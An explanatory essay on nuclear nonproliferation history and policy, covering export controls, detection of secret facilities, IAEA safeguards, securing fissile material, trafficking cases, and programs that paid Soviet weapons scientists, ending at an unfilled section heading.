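Even the officials who ran the campaign against Pakistan's nuclear program expected only to "delay" it or set it back, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. The length of the delay is unknown because nobody knows how fast Pakistan would have progressed with unrestricted access to suppliers. Iran's trouble finding centrifuge parts is better evidence that controls can slow a program, though its inexperience may explain some of the difficulty.

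Controls also made programs more expensive and less reliable. Buyers who could not go to ordinary suppliers had to pay whatever Khan charged. Much of what he sold was second-hand, and some was so bad that he had to replace it. Libya left much of its equipment barely unpacked, partly because it lacked the expertise to use it.

The most serious criticism of export controls is that they encouraged states to make the equipment themselves. George Vest, the American official who helped negotiate the 1975 guidelines, warned Kissinger at the time that the guidelines could not prevent "indigenous" development. Iran started with Khan's designs and has since developed at least ten centrifuge models. A state that builds its own machines also places fewer suspicious orders for suppliers to report. Scott Kemp, a centrifuge specialist, argues that most states could build simple centrifuges without foreign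 help.

Selling finished plants to states that wanted nuclear weapons would have been worse than leaving them to develop their own equipment. Israel got its reprocessing plant from French builders, and Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant they had helped with was working. A state that has to develop its own equipment usually needs more time. It may still have to buy some parts abroad, as Iran and North Korea did, and each purchase gives intelligence agencies a chance to notice the program.

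Export controls do little to stop a seller that makes its own equipment and ignores the rules. North Korea can now produce much of what a weapons program needs. It has already helped Syria build a reactor, and it had no licensing office that would have refused the sale.

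## Finding undeclared nuclear facilities

A state that makes its own centrifuges places few suspicious orders to trace, so other governments have to find the plant itself. National intelligence agencies do most of the searching. The IAEA began looking seriously for undeclared facilities only in the 1990s, and private analysts with commercial satellite images joined in about a decade later.

### What each method can reveal

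Satellites cover the most ground. Optical images show buildings, roads, fences and digging, and a series of images shows how fast a site is growing. Thermal sensors detect warm water or hot roofs, which can indicate that a reactor is running. Radar works at night and through cloud. Open Nuclear Network's *Usage of Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring* includes remote uranium mines and mills among the sites that radar can help monitor.

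The IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua. Karen Steinmaus, who heads one of the IAEA's analysis sections, says the images are especially important where inspectors have no access. Inspectors now have no access to Iran's bombed enrichment plants; in June 2026, the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had not been inside them for almost a year.

But satellite images don't show what is inside a building. Burr (2014) recounts in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* that American analysts knew in 1963 about the enrichment plant China was building at Lanzhou, but thought it was too small to supply a bomb. In August 1964 they still considered the plant incomplete, but it produced the uranium for China's first test that October.

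Environmental sampling can reveal what happened inside a building. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. The mix of isotopes shows how enriched the uranium is, or roughly when the plutonium was separated. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples, but they still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles came from second-hand centrifuge parts, and later tests on parts from Pakistan largely supported this. The samples exposed undeclared centrifuge work but did not prove that Iran had made highly enriched uranium.

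Inspectors usually have to know where to sample. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, concluded in 1995 that environmental monitoring could greatly improve detection at known sites and significantly improve the chances of finding unknown ones. Sampling air, water or soil across a whole region is harder. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* says such sampling can detect a small enrichment plant only from a limited distance, which is a problem in a country three times the size of France.

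Trade records can expose a program before anyone starts building, but they rarely show where the goods will end up, and most dual-use goods have innocent buyers. Intercepted calls and messages may reveal plans and names, though listeners can misunderstand them. Defectors can explain what a building is for, which is often what investigators still need to know, but some exaggerate to win asylum or to encourage a foreign government to overthrow their own.

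Outside analysts can publish what they find because they have no secret sources to protect. In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, a small Washington group, used commercial satellite images to identify Iran's site at Natanz as a probable enrichment plant. In 2021 researchers in California found about 120 new missile silos in a Chinese desert. These analysts depend heavily on knowing roughly where to look, and they have no right to inspect the sites.

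### Why reactors are easier to find than centrifuge plants

A reactor that makes useful amounts of plutonium also makes a lot of heat, which has to go into a river, a lake or the air. It takes years of heavy construction, and specialists can often recognize its layout from above. A state also needs a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. The plant may be hard to recognize, but it releases krypton gas, which sensitive instruments can sometimes detect from far away.

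A centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building, uses a modest amount of electricity and releases very little material. Glaser, Walker and Patton (2016) conclude in *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that both kinds of plant have weak physical signatures, which limits remote sensing. They see some promise in better commercial images and in a laboratory technique that could make wide-area sampling more sensitive.

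Reactors are easiest to find once they are running and giving off heat. Syria's reactor at Al Kibar had not yet produced any heat when Israel identified it, and from above it looked like an ordinary building. American analysts had noticed the construction but had not worked out its purpose.

### Seven discoveries

| Site | How it came to light | Time since work began | Distance from a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
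| Dimona, Israel | An American company employee told US diplomats in July 1960 | About two years | About seven years |
| China before 1964 | American aircraft and satellites photographed the main sites, including a reactor in 1963 and the test site in 1964 | Several years | First test about seven weeks after analysts confirmed the test site |
| Iraq before 1991 | Inspectors found it after the Gulf War, with help from a defector and satellite images | About nine years | Perhaps under a year for one bomb made with imported reactor fuel; otherwise years |
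| North Korea, 1992 | IAEA samples contradicted its account of its plutonium | About three years after the first undeclared separation | Possibly enough plutonium for one or two bombs; first test in 2006 |
| Natanz, Iran, 2002 | An exile group announced it; American intelligence apparently already knew | One to two years | Years; enrichment there began in 2006 |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside | About six years | Reactor nearly ready, but no known reprocessing plant |
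| Fordow, Iran, 2009 | American, British and French intelligence watched it; Iran reported it days before they went public | At least two years | No centrifuges running; probably a year or more after starting up |

As far as anyone knows, all seven were found before the state had a bomb. Three of the six states, Israel, China and North Korea, built one anyway. The table leaves out plants nobody has found, so it can't show how often searches succeed.

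The United States discovered Dimona mostly by luck. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes how the company employee heard about the reactor from an Israeli oil executive. American officials had already missed several clues. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor, and analysts assumed he meant a small one that the United States was supplying. In June 1959 Norway told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, which some reactors need, but a memo about the sale did not reach the CIA or senior State Department officials until December 1960. When the American ambassador asked about the construction site during a helicopter trip in September 1960, his Israeli host told him it was a textile plant.

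Cohen and Burr think discovering Dimona a year or two earlier might have ended the project, because the United States could have pressed France and Norway to stop helping. That is possible, but when the Eisenhower administration did find out, it avoided a confrontation, asking questions and encouraging Israel to accept inspections.

Even after American analysts found Israel's Dimona site, they did not agree for long on what it was. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a December 1960 report that correctly stated that Dimona would have a reprocessing plant and was for weapons. Until the late 1960s, every later American report that Burr and Cohen know of treated the reprocessing question as open, although Israel had two nuclear weapons by June 1967.

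China was a different kind of failure, because analysts had good photographs but reasoned incorrectly. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) concluded on 26 August that Lop Nor was a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months. The analysts admitted it was "incongruous" to prepare a site without having a bomb nearly ready to test. But they had identified only one operating source of bomb material, a reactor at Baotou that had started too recently to supply a bomb that soon. They therefore judged that China would probably not test until after the end of the year, but it tested on 16 October.

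### The program beside the inspected buildings

Israel bombed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in June 1981. Iraq then expanded its secret uranium enrichment program and put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, which uses huge magnets to sort atoms by weight. The United States had used this method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few analysts expected anyone to revive it.

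Iraq's main research center was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors went there about twice a year to check the declared fuel for its research reactors, and they found it in place. In other buildings at the same center, Iraqi scientists were developing enrichment equipment and had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium. The inspectors' job was to check declared material at agreed points. The agency could in theory demand a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for a hidden plant, and no government had given it evidence that would have justified one.

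Iraq built its first electromagnetic production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and started a second at Ash Sharqat. American intelligence knew that Iraq wanted a bomb and was buying equipment for one, but it badly underestimated the program. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear program and let inspectors go anywhere. Iraq denied having a weapons program, but then a defector described the magnets, and satellite images showed Iraqis moving large round objects between sites. On 28 June 1991 inspectors arrived at a military base near Fallujah as loaded trucks were leaving. Soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the equipment. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in July. In September another team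 found weapon design documents in Baghdad, and when the inspectors refused to give them up, Iraqi guards held them in a car park for four days.

CSIS reports that Iraq had roughly 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and might have been less than a year from a test. The uranium was imported reactor fuel that the IAEA had been inspecting all along. Iraq's own plants had produced only small amounts of mostly low-enriched uranium. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash program to take the reactor fuel and make a single bomb, and the estimate of less than a year depends on that plan. Inspectors visited every six months, so they might have noticed the missing fuel too late. Iraq admitted the crash program only in 1995, after the former head of its weapons programs defected.

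### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA had been checking whether states' declarations were correct, meaning that declared material was where it should be. Iraq's case led the agency's board to confirm, between 1991 and 1993, that it also had to check whether declarations were complete, meaning that there was no other material elsewhere. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* adds that North Korea's false declarations and South Africa's announcement that it had dismantled its arsenal also showed that inspectors needed more tools.

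The agency began taking environmental samples and using commercial satellite images, but it needed each state's consent for wider access. In May 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that a state can add to its existing one. A state that does so must describe much more of its nuclear activity, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and exports of specialized equipment. It must also say what every building on a nuclear site is for.

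Inspectors can then ask to enter any building on such a site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there. They can also request access elsewhere in the country to take environmental samples and resolve a question. The state may protect commercial or military secrets during the visit, so the protocol gives inspectors much less power than they had in Iraq after 1991. The protocol would have helped at Tuwaitha, where inspectors could have asked to see the neighboring buildings, but they could not have found Tarmiya without a reason to go there.

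The protocol was in force in 144 states at the end of June 2025, while 47 states with safeguards agreements had not brought one into force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Those 47 included Argentina, Brazil and Egypt. Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, according to the European Union. Iran applied the protocol from January 2016 until February 2021, when it stopped in response to American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran later announced an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors have not been able to locate.

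The IAEA also changed how it decides what to look for. Its analysts work out every route a particular state could take to get material for a bomb, including routes through a hidden plant. They estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or five years or more. The agency does more checking on shorter routes and on those involving the most sensitive material. By June 2025 it had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. In almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell, so more of the search for hidden plants now depends on analysis at headquarters.

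### False alarms

American analysts had missed a large Iraqi program before 1991, and many were determined not to miss another. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. An important piece of evidence for this was a purchase of aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought there was too little evidence of a revived program. President Bush also told Congress in January 2003 that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

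IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported to the Security Council that they had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence of a revived program. He said that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that documents describing a uranium sale by Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded thirteen days later. In 2004, American-led investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had not restarted it.

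The inspectors were right in 2003, but governments that favored war did not believe them. Inspectors had also reported nothing wrong in the 1980s, and Iraq had lied to them repeatedly after 1991. But by 2003 they had much greater powers and had spent years dismantling the program, so finding nothing was far stronger evidence than it had been in the 1980s.

The alarm over Iraq's weapons also shows how each method can mislead. A real purchase had an innocent explanation, and some defectors made up stories about the weapons. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell played recordings of Iraqi officers discussing the removal of forbidden items before an inspection. He presented the recordings as proof that Iraq was hiding such items, but the officers were apparently trying to make sure nothing banned was left.

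Other false alarms ended better. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The United States negotiated a visit, and in May 1999 its inspectors found mostly empty tunnels that were unsuitable for a reactor. In 2011 journalists reported suspicions that a complex at Hasakah in Syria was an enrichment plant. Its layout resembled that of a centrifuge plant A. Q. Khan had planned for Libya, but outside analysts identified the complex as a cotton-spinning factory.

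A visit can also give false reassurance. The Washington Institute complains that inspectors visiting Iran did not use satellite positioning equipment to confirm they were at the right sites, because they wanted to avoid creating mistrust. Iran then presented their lack of findings as evidence that it had done nothing wrong.

### Intelligence that states keep to themselves

Governments often know about a site long before they tell the IAEA. American, British and French agencies had watched Fordow for several years before their leaders revealed it in September 2009. The United States told the IAEA about Al Kibar in April 2008, seven months after Israel had bombed it. Inspectors visited that June and found uranium particles, but Syria had already removed the wreckage and put up a new building. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

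Intelligence agencies have reasons to keep what they find secret. Telling an international agency may expose an informant or show the target which calls they are listening to. Staying quiet also lets them learn more, as Western agencies hoped to do with Khan's network. Allies withhold information from each other for political reasons too. Cohen and Burr write that some British officials wanted to tell the United States about the heavy water sale to Israel, but the British government never did.

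Sharing intelligence with inspectors can make inspections much more effective. In 1993 the United States showed the IAEA's board satellite images of two sites where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. The images supported what inspectors had found in their own samples, and the board backed a demand for a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT, but other governments now knew that its declaration was false.

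Sharing intelligence with the IAEA also gives outsiders a chance to catch mistakes. The United States gave the agency the Niger documents in February 2003, and it quickly found that they were forgeries, partly by checking names and dates against public sources. If the IAEA had received them months earlier, it might have discredited the claim that Iraq sought uranium from Niger before that claim became part of the argument for war.

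### Whether hiding is getting easier

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that detection is ahead of concealment today but that the advantage is shifting toward states that want to hide nuclear programs. Tools that could help a secret program, such as 3D printing, design software and AI models that replace scarce experts, improve steadily because companies develop them for other customers. But detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program.

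Their model gives each side a score. Detection starts at 50 and hiding at 20, and the chance of detecting a secret program depends on the gap between them:

*chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (hiding score − detection score)))*

If the hiding and detection scores are equal, the chance of detection is 55 percent, and it never falls below 10 percent, however good hiding becomes. In the baseline case, AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, and hiding overtakes detection after a little over six years. The model assumes one secret attempt every 20 years on average. In a second version, once hiding has a large lead, up to four times as many states make an attempt.

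The table shows the resulting chance of at least one undetected program within ten years. "Large upgrades" means three major improvements in detection, in the first, third and sixth years.

| AI progress (doubling time of hiding tools) | Ordinary upgrades | Large upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (36 months) | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
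| Disruptive (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection works well in the slower cases and much less well in the fastest one. Allison and Herzog conclude that rapid AI progress would make it more useful to control the technologies themselves, including AI model weights, and to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

The model is offered as a way to structure the problem, not as a prediction. Its scores are assumptions, and some are hard to reconcile with history. With a gap of 30 points, the formula gives today's detectors a better than 99.9 percent chance of success, yet Al Kibar went unidentified for about six years. The seven-month doubling time comes from a measure of general AI progress, and an AI system that is twice as good at engineering does not make a plant twice as hard to find. The state still needs uranium,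 equipment and a building, which the model represents only by capping the hiding score.

The direction of change is more believable than the percentages, especially for centrifuge plants, which were already hard to find. In the paper's own tests, the results depended most on how many states try to build secret facilities when hiding them looks easy, and on the minimum chance of detection. The paper suggests security assurances to reduce the number of states that try, and wider environmental sampling to raise the minimum chance of detection.

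## Keeping fissile material from thieves and terrorists

Only states have made fissile material, and a terrorist group has almost no chance of building an enrichment plant. A group that wants a nuclear bomb therefore has to steal the material, buy it from a thief or persuade a government to hand it over. Such groups, and the thieves who might supply them, are the closest nuclear counterpart to people who would misuse an AI model.

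The demand-side measures that work on governments are little use against terrorist groups. Al-Qaeda has no trade to lose, and nobody can offer it a security guarantee. Litwak's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* takes the intentions of such groups as given and argues that prevention depends on denying them the capability. If all fissile material is well secured, a government can stop nuclear terrorists without knowing who they are.

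### Guards and locks

Each government protects its own nuclear material, typically with fences, sensors, vaults and guards. Some also send mock attackers to test the defenses. American sites still occasionally fail these tests, though less often than in past decades, according to *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center. An international convention on protecting nuclear material originally covered only international transport. Since 2016, an amendment has also covered storage and use within the countries that accept it.

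Employees are the hardest people to guard against. Insiders seem to have taken part in every known theft of nuclear material, so sites check employees' backgrounds and limit what any one person can reach. These measures involve watching only the people who work near the material, and they don't always succeed. In 2014, an insider wrecked the turbine of a Belgian power reactor, and investigators could not identify who it was. Investigators also learned that two employees had left to fight in Syria two years earlier, one of them after passing his background checks and working at the plant for three years.

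Security was at its worst when the Soviet Union broke up, with 22,000 short-range nuclear weapons spread over 14 of its 15 republics. Dick Cheney, then the US defense secretary, said in December 1991 that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, as many as 250 could go missing. Congress funded a program, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that helped move the weapons to Russia and secure them and the fissile material there. Other aid went to weapons scientists. The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2018) writes in *Nuclear Terrorism* that more than 25 years later, nobody had found a single loose weapon.

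Most of this cooperation ended after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The Belfer Center points out that the United States also lost an important way of learning how well Russia guards its stocks, which are the largest in the world.

### Removing the material

A site with no fissile material doesn't need guarding against nuclear theft, so governments have tried to remove highly enriched uranium from places that can do without it, mostly civilian research reactors. These reactors make neutrons for experiments and for producing medical isotopes, and many ran on uranium suitable for weapons. In 2016 the US National Academies put civilian stocks of highly enriched uranium at just over 60 tons. Military stocks were about 20 times as large, but civilian sites often had less money and weaker protection.

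To convert a reactor, engineers replace its fuel with uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. They have to design the new fuel so that the reactor can still do its job, and as late as 2006 specialists doubted that this was possible for the most powerful research reactors. The NNSA, the American agency that runs much of this work, counts 111 reactors worldwide that have converted or shut down. Medical isotope producers promised in 2012 to stop using highly enriched uranium by 2015. They missed that date, but all the major producers of the most widely used isotope have now switched, according to NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026). They had been using 40 to 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year.

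The old fuel still has to be removed, and Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) describes a recent case. The reactor had been shut since the early 1990s, but about 13.5 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium was still in Venezuela. American, Venezuelan and IAEA staff packed the uranium into a transport cask and loaded it onto a British-supplied ship, which took it to a government site in South Carolina. A chemical plant there will process it for reuse. The work took a few months and came shortly after the United States ousted and arrested Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

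Allison counts 52 states with weapons-usable material in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016. Much of the later progress came around a series of four summits that President Obama started in 2010, where leaders had to announce what they had done. NTI's count in 2026 is still 24. Before Venezuela gave up its last highly enriched uranium, no country had done so for eight years. Venezuela was not publicly known to have any, so the public counts may be missing other small stocks.

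*The Final Stretch* (2020), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that governments had removed nearly 7 tons of highly enriched uranium from civilian sites by April 2020. That is about half a percent of the world total in the National Academies' figures. But a terrorist needs only enough for one bomb, so the number of poorly guarded sites with that much matters more than the total amount removed.

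Ukraine is the best argument for removing fissile material. In 2010 it had enough for about 15 bombs, by Allison's estimate, at sites including Kharkiv and Sevastopol. It shipped out the last of this material in 2012. Two years later Russia seized Sevastopol, and Kharkiv has since been close to the front line of a much larger war. No guard force could have guaranteed the material's safety through these events.

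Removal is also cheap by military standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* lists $496 million for the NNSA's material management and minimization program in fiscal year 2024. The administration requested $377 million for the following year.

### What police and detectors have found

If guards fail, governments can try to intercept the material in transit. Between the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 2018, the United States installed 1,300 radiation detectors at its ports. They scan cargo and vehicles, most of which belong to people who have nothing to do with nuclear smuggling. The Belfer Center thinks stopping a bomb at a border would still be very hard, because traffic is enormous and the materials are small and only weakly radioactive. Police work has a better record. It led to each of the first three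 seizures listed in Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, and an anonymous tip led Czech police to the smugglers in a fourth case.

Since 1995 the IAEA has run a database of nuclear and other radioactive material that has gone astray, to which 145 member states report voluntarily. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives a total of 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Only 14 percent involved nuclear material of any kind, and most of that was useless for a nuclear bomb without enrichment. Many of the rest involved items such as industrial gauges and medical sources. A thief could use some of these in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactivity with ordinary explosives, but not in a nuclear bomb.

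| Likely purpose | Incidents, 1993–2025 |
|---|---|
| Trafficking or malicious use | 359 |
| Unclear | 1,120 |
| Neither trafficking nor malicious use | 3,147 |

Very few of the trafficking cases involved material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. The IAEA's *ITDB Factsheet 2019* (2019) lists 12 with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium between 1993 and 2018. An earlier IAEA count was higher, at 18 for the period up to 2004, perhaps because it included four plutonium neutron sources that the agency now lists separately. The Belfer Center, which counts from 1992 and uses other public records, finds nearly 20 seizures. Most were of a few grams, and the last one measured in kilograms was in 1994.

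The table shows the best-known early cases, drawn from Atomic Archive, The Christian Science Monitor's *Trafficking of nuclear material* and the British-American think tank BASIC (2014).

| Date | Place of seizure | Material | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1992 | Russia | 1.5 kg of uranium enriched to 90% | Came from a research enterprise called Luch |
| May 1993 | Vilnius, Lithuania | 0.1 kg enriched to 50% | In a bank vault, with 4 tonnes of another metal |
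| July 1993 | Andreeva Guba, Russia | 1.8 kg enriched to 36% | Two naval servicemen stole it from their base |
| March 1994 | St. Petersburg, Russia | About 3 kg, highly enriched | Three people tried to sell it; little corroboration |
| May 1994 | Tengen, Germany | 6 g of plutonium | Police found it while investigating a businessman |
| December 1994 | Prague, Czech Republic | A few kg, highly enriched | In a parked car, after months of looking for a buyer |

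The uranium in all these cases totals 9 or 10 kilograms, far less than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The case closest to a bomb-sized theft was a 1998 plot by insiders that Russia's security service said it had stopped. Police in Europe also seized stolen material in 2003, 2006, 2010 and 2011.

These figures include only material that somebody caught and reported. In all but one of the seizures the Belfer Center studied, nobody has publicly confirmed which site the material came from, and it isn't clear that the sites had noticed the loss. Some sellers said they were offering samples of larger stocks, which never turned up. They may have been lying to attract buyers. But up to 2 kilograms of highly enriched uranium did disappear from an institute in Sukhumi, in a breakaway region of Georgia, during the fighting of the 1990s. Inspectors who returned in 1997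 could not find it.

The buyers in the early cases were mostly undercover police or intelligence agents. This suggests there were few real customers, though a successful sale to one would probably have gone unrecorded.

### Two groups that tried

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. It had plenty of money, trained scientists and followers in Russia, where it apparently hoped to buy a warhead. It also looked for uranium on a sheep station it had bought in Australia, but natural uranium was useless to it without an enrichment plant. The cult turned to chemical weapons and released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing 13 people.

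American intelligence had not noticed Aum's weapons programs before the attack. The group had money, scientists and the intent to commit mass murder, but it failed to get a nuclear bomb. It did succeed with sarin, which needs no ingredient as scarce as fissile material. Control of materials seems to have made up for poor knowledge of intentions only in the nuclear case.

The evidence on al-Qaeda is more disputed. A defector, Jamal al-Fadl, said the group tried to buy uranium in Sudan around 1993 for $1.5 million and received a fake. The political scientist John Mueller doubts this in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He notes that Fadl had stolen $110,000 from al-Qaeda and received nearly $1 million from the American government, and that two other men with knowledge of the supposed deal said it never happened.

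The Belfer Center describes stronger evidence, an al-Qaeda nuclear project that reported to Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Its members repeatedly tried to obtain material and recruit experts, and they got as far as testing conventional explosives in the Afghan desert. Al-Qaeda seems to have been serious about getting a bomb, but there is no public evidence that it ever had any fissile material. The Islamic State had the territory and money of a state for a few years, but the Belfer Center found no public evidence that it made a focused nuclear effort.

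### Why no group has succeeded

Mueller thinks the task was always too hard. He lists 20 barriers between a group and a nuclear explosion, from finding poorly guarded uranium and corrupting insiders who stay loyal to building a device that works without a test. A group has to get past every one. If it has a 50 percent chance at each, which Mueller considers generous, its overall chance is:

*0.5²⁰ = about 1 in 1,000,000*

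With a one in three chance at each barrier, the answer is about 1 in 3.5 billion.

Matthew Bunn, who co-wrote the Belfer Center report, calls this a beginner's mistake in risk analysis. Mueller had no data behind his probabilities, and some of his barriers did not exist in any real theft. The barriers also depend on each other, since a group skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next, and a group that fails at many of them can try again. Mueller anticipated such objections, arguing that the chance of success would still be tiny if it were a thousand times higher. But the result is very sensitive to the starting guess. If a group has an 80 percent chance of getting past each barrier, its chance of getting past all 20 is about 1 in 87.

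Allison made the opposite forecast. In 2004 he wrote that, without much more prevention, terrorists would more likely than not explode a nuclear bomb within a decade. He bet colleagues $51 to $49 on it and lost. In 2018 he put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51 percent or more, and again no attack occurred. He had defended the first forecast by comparing it to a slightly weighted coin, since one toss that lands the wrong way is weak evidence about the weighting.

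He was right about one decade, but two have now passed. If the chance were 51 percent in each decade, two quiet decades would happen only 24 percent of the time. If it were 1 percent, they would happen 98 percent of the time, so the record favors the lower figure by about four to one. We can't use the record to tell 1 percent from one in a million, because both make two quiet decades almost certain.

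Allison and Bunn would answer that governments made an attack less likely. Allison credits the removal of material, the campaign that killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders, and the doubling of American intelligence budgets, much of which paid for finding terrorists. So even he doesn't credit securing material alone. The Belfer Center allows for some luck and some exaggeration of the threat but thinks policy reduced the risk significantly.

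The timing of the seizures only partly supports this. Seizures of kilogram quantities stopped after 1994, before most of the American-funded upgrades in Russia were finished. Better security may well explain why they did not resume, but Russian nuclear workers also began to earn a decent living again. Mueller's explanation is not fully tested either, because no group is known to have had enough material for a bomb and then faced the later barriers. Government studies in several countries have concluded that a sophisticated group could plausibly build a crude device if it had the material.

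The two sides disagree much less about what to do. Bunn and Roth (2017) call a terrorist nuclear bomb a "low-probability event" and base their case on how much damage it would do. Mueller, who thinks most spending on the threat is wasteful, still supports securing fissile material and calls the Nunn-Lugar program desirable and rather inexpensive. He also wants a reliable inventory of the world's stocks, so that the police could start searching as soon as any material went missing.

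## Dealing with the scientists who know how

Guards can lock up plutonium and inspectors can weigh it, but neither can do much about what a physicist remembers. A scientist who teaches someone else still has the knowledge, so inspectors can't detect the transfer by checking for a loss, as they can with plutonium. Governments classify documents and restrict their weapons scientists' travel, but scientists also retire, lose their jobs and take on students.

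Scientists can pass on what they know without leaving home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that in the former Soviet states the danger increasingly came from training foreigners rather than from scientists moving abroad. In July 1998 the Russian government closed a program for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on national security grounds.

Foreign governments have tried to keep scientists who know how to build nuclear weapons out of weapons programs by paying them to do civilian work and, in other cases, by killing them.

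### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it had between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists with experience in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. State funding for science then fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a 2004 lecture. PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, mentions reports of nuclear physicists on hunger strike or looking for work as tram operators. Western governments feared that some would take jobs in Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

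In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up a science center in Moscow that would pay weapons scientists for peaceful research. A similar center in Kyiv followed. The Nunn-Lugar program, which also helped secure Soviet warheads, funded the American share until the State Department took over in 1996.

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how a grant worked. A team at a weapons institute proposed a civilian project, such as a cancer drug or a way to make reactors safer. The team's government had to approve the proposal and certify that the senior members were weapons experts. The center then sent it to the countries that might pay for it.

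Officials in Washington checked whether the institute was working with countries such as Iran, and outside scientists judged the quality of the research. Officials also looked for military uses, and turned down a rocket that could launch several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. They wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team. For a meeting in March 2001, they reviewed 148 proposals, found 92 acceptable and had enough money for 31.

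The center paid the scientists directly into their personal bank accounts. A senior scientist got $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average worker earned about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Center staff visited each project at least once, interviewed the scientists in private and checked their timesheets. Officials in Kyiv told the auditors that the worst violation they had found was by a man who charged for days he had spent in the hospital and then paid the money back.

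By early 2001, the two centers had received $328.5 million for projects and employed about 21,000 senior scientists, between 28 and 70 percent of the total, depending on the estimate used. The Moscow center continued operating, and by 2012 it had spent more than $860 million on about 74,000 people, many of them junior staff, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). That is less than $12,000 per person, including equipment and overheads.

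Most of the scientists worked on these projects only part-time. In 2000, three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent 100 days or less on them. GAO found that the State Department knew little about what the scientists did outside the projects. The agreements did not prohibit Russian scientists from designing nuclear weapons for their own institutes during the rest of the year. That work was a lesser concern because Russia already had nuclear weapons, and the main worry was that its scientists would help someone else get them.

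### Whether the grants worked

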